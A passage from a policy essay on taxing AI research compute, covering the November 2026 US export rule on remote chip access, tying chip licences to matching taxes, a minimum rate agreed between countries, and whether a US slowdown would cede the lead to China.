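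The EU can have verifiers measure a steel mill's emissions, and it uses default values when producers don't supply figures. American officials could likewise assume a high figure for any lab that kept its accounts secret. In the studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border charges lowered average predicted carbon leakage from 14 percent to 6 percent.

This remedy leaves a serious gap in dealing with catastrophic risk, because a lab that doesn't sell in the US owes nothing, however dangerous its models are. Many of the strongest Chinese models are also free to download, and when an American company runs one on its own chips, there is no sale to tax. A government could instead tax the company that runs the model, but that would do little to slow the lab that trained it.

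### The chip rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the US extended its control over computing abroad, using licenses rather than taxes. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing over the internet was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

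The new rule controls the chips and still doesn't treat the rental as an export. Anyone who ships, resells or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the test is where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, regardless of the data center's location or the nationality of the subsidiary that signs the contract.

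"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. With that many, a company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in five months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take 14 years. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't stay below the limit just by spreading a single job over several buildings. The customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers and use them for separate experiments.

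The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Data centers that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a place on its trade blacklist. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

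A second part requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if exporters report the shipments every month.

The US claims authority over a chip in Malaysia because American technology went into it, and it can trace a chain of subsidiaries to the parent company. For a compute tax, it could use the same two tests to find an American lab's foreign computing. The monthly reports will already record much of what American companies send to those five countries. The rule itself doesn't slow American labs, because they can still build in those countries.

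It is unclear whether the rule, which is only weeks old, will work, because it depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deals contestable. Refusing a license is easier than collecting a tax, because BIS only has to stop a shipment and doesn't need yearly accounts of how the chips were used.

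### Chips only for countries with the same tax

The US could get other countries to tax research compute by licensing large chip exports only to those that match the US rate. A lab would then save no tax by moving to one of them.

There is a precedent for such conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) began case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China that the bureau had previously presumed it would deny. The conditions include a cap on volume at half of what the seller ships of the same product to American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, the buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries. Requiring a matching tax would go further, because it would bind the host country's parliament as well as the buyer.

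Allies might resist a demand that they tax computing equally. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and sorted countries into tiers. Industry and friendly governments protested, and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it. A demand for equal taxes would probably meet similar protests, though the host countries would keep the revenue.

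### A minimum rate agreed between countries

In 2021 more than 130 countries tried to stop one kind of tax competition by agreeing that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. If one country charges less, the parent company's home country can collect the difference. For example, a subsidiary that earns $100 million in a country with a 9 percent rate pays $9 million there, and the home country can collect the other $6 million. The low rate then no longer attracts the company, and the low-tax country gives up revenue it could have collected.

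The same design would work for compute. Suppose the agreed minimum is 50 percent and a lab spends $1 billion on research compute in a country that charges 10 percent. The lab pays $100 million to that country and $400 million to its home country. Its total would still be $500 million if the host charged the full 50 percent, so the host might as well do so and collect all of it.

The agreement on profits also shows how such a scheme can fail. The US never adopted its rules, and in January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from top-up taxes by any country except the one where the profit arises. A minimum tax on compute that left out the US would be nearly useless, because almost all the companies it was meant to slow are American. With US support, it would need far fewer members than the profit agreement, since few countries have enough power and chips to host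 frontier training. China would be the hard case because it has its own labs and chipmakers.

### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

Of these remedies, only a treaty that includes China would cover Chinese labs that train at home on Chinese chips. ITIF expects a compute tax to weaken American leadership in AI. Faivre and Cen point out that this could happen even if no company moved, because higher costs would leave labs with less to spend on research. American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so a tax that delayed American labs by a year might put them behind.

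In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) answers that this lead in research is the wrong thing to protect, because a rival could wipe it out overnight by stealing a model. Parrack argues that the lasting advantage is in compute and puts the US ahead of China there by about nine to one.

The argument has two parts. First, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Second, the US could run many more AI systems than China even if the two countries' models were equally good. If the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and China puts half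 a unit into research, an American lab can match that with half a unit. The US then has 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's remaining half unit.

Parrack also doubts that labs would lose much time by slowing down. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays. A slowdown would also give labs time to protect their models from foreign spies.

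Parrack discusses limits on research spending in general, not a tax, but the figures can be used to estimate a tax's effect. With a fixed budget, a 250 percent tax would cut a lab's research compute by a factor of 3.5, to the level of its Chinese counterpart. By the delay formula, that would set the lab back about 11 months. This estimate applies only to a tax on research. If every American company paid 250 percent on all its AI compute and kept its budget fixed, purchases would fall by 71 percent and the ninefold American lead would shrink toward 2.6 to 1. The argument therefore supports a cap on research, or a tax on research alone, over a levy on every chip.

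The size of the lead is uncertain. RAND's shares imply a ratio of 6.4 to 1. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the US and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, or about 3 to 1, though the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers. If the leading lab's advantage shrank in proportion, it would fall from 3.5 to 2.5 under RAND's ratio, and the tax needed to bring the two labs level would fall to 150 percent.

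Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept competing. This is a serious problem for the first part of the argument, because China's 12 percent of total compute is about as much as OpenAI uses, so a pooled Chinese effort could match the largest American lab even before a tax. But pooling would leave China with no compute to serve customers, and the US government could respond by having its own labs share research.

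Another objection is that export controls might fail while the US slows down. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, policymakers leave loopholes open and Chinese companies use them to catch up. The November rule formally closes one of those loopholes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* is more confident that China can't soon replace the chips that the controls block. It predicts that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, the period it considers crucial, because SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. If that is right, the risk comes mostly from smuggling and rented chips, which the US can do something about.

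The third objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. A tax makes this more likely than a cap does. If the government set a 250 percent tax expecting an elasticity of 1 and the true figure was 2, research compute would fall to a twelfth of its untaxed level instead of between a third and a quarter, leaving it well below the Chinese lab's. The law could guard against this by letting officials suspend the tax if tests showed Chinese models catching up with American ones. Chinese labs also learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them somewhat too.

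A Lawfare article argues more broadly against the idea that the US can't risk regulating AI because China won't, calling it one of two fallacies behind American policy. The compute figures support the article's view for a modest slowdown, but much less for a long one, because Chinese chipmakers would have more time to improve and a tax on American research would not stop them.
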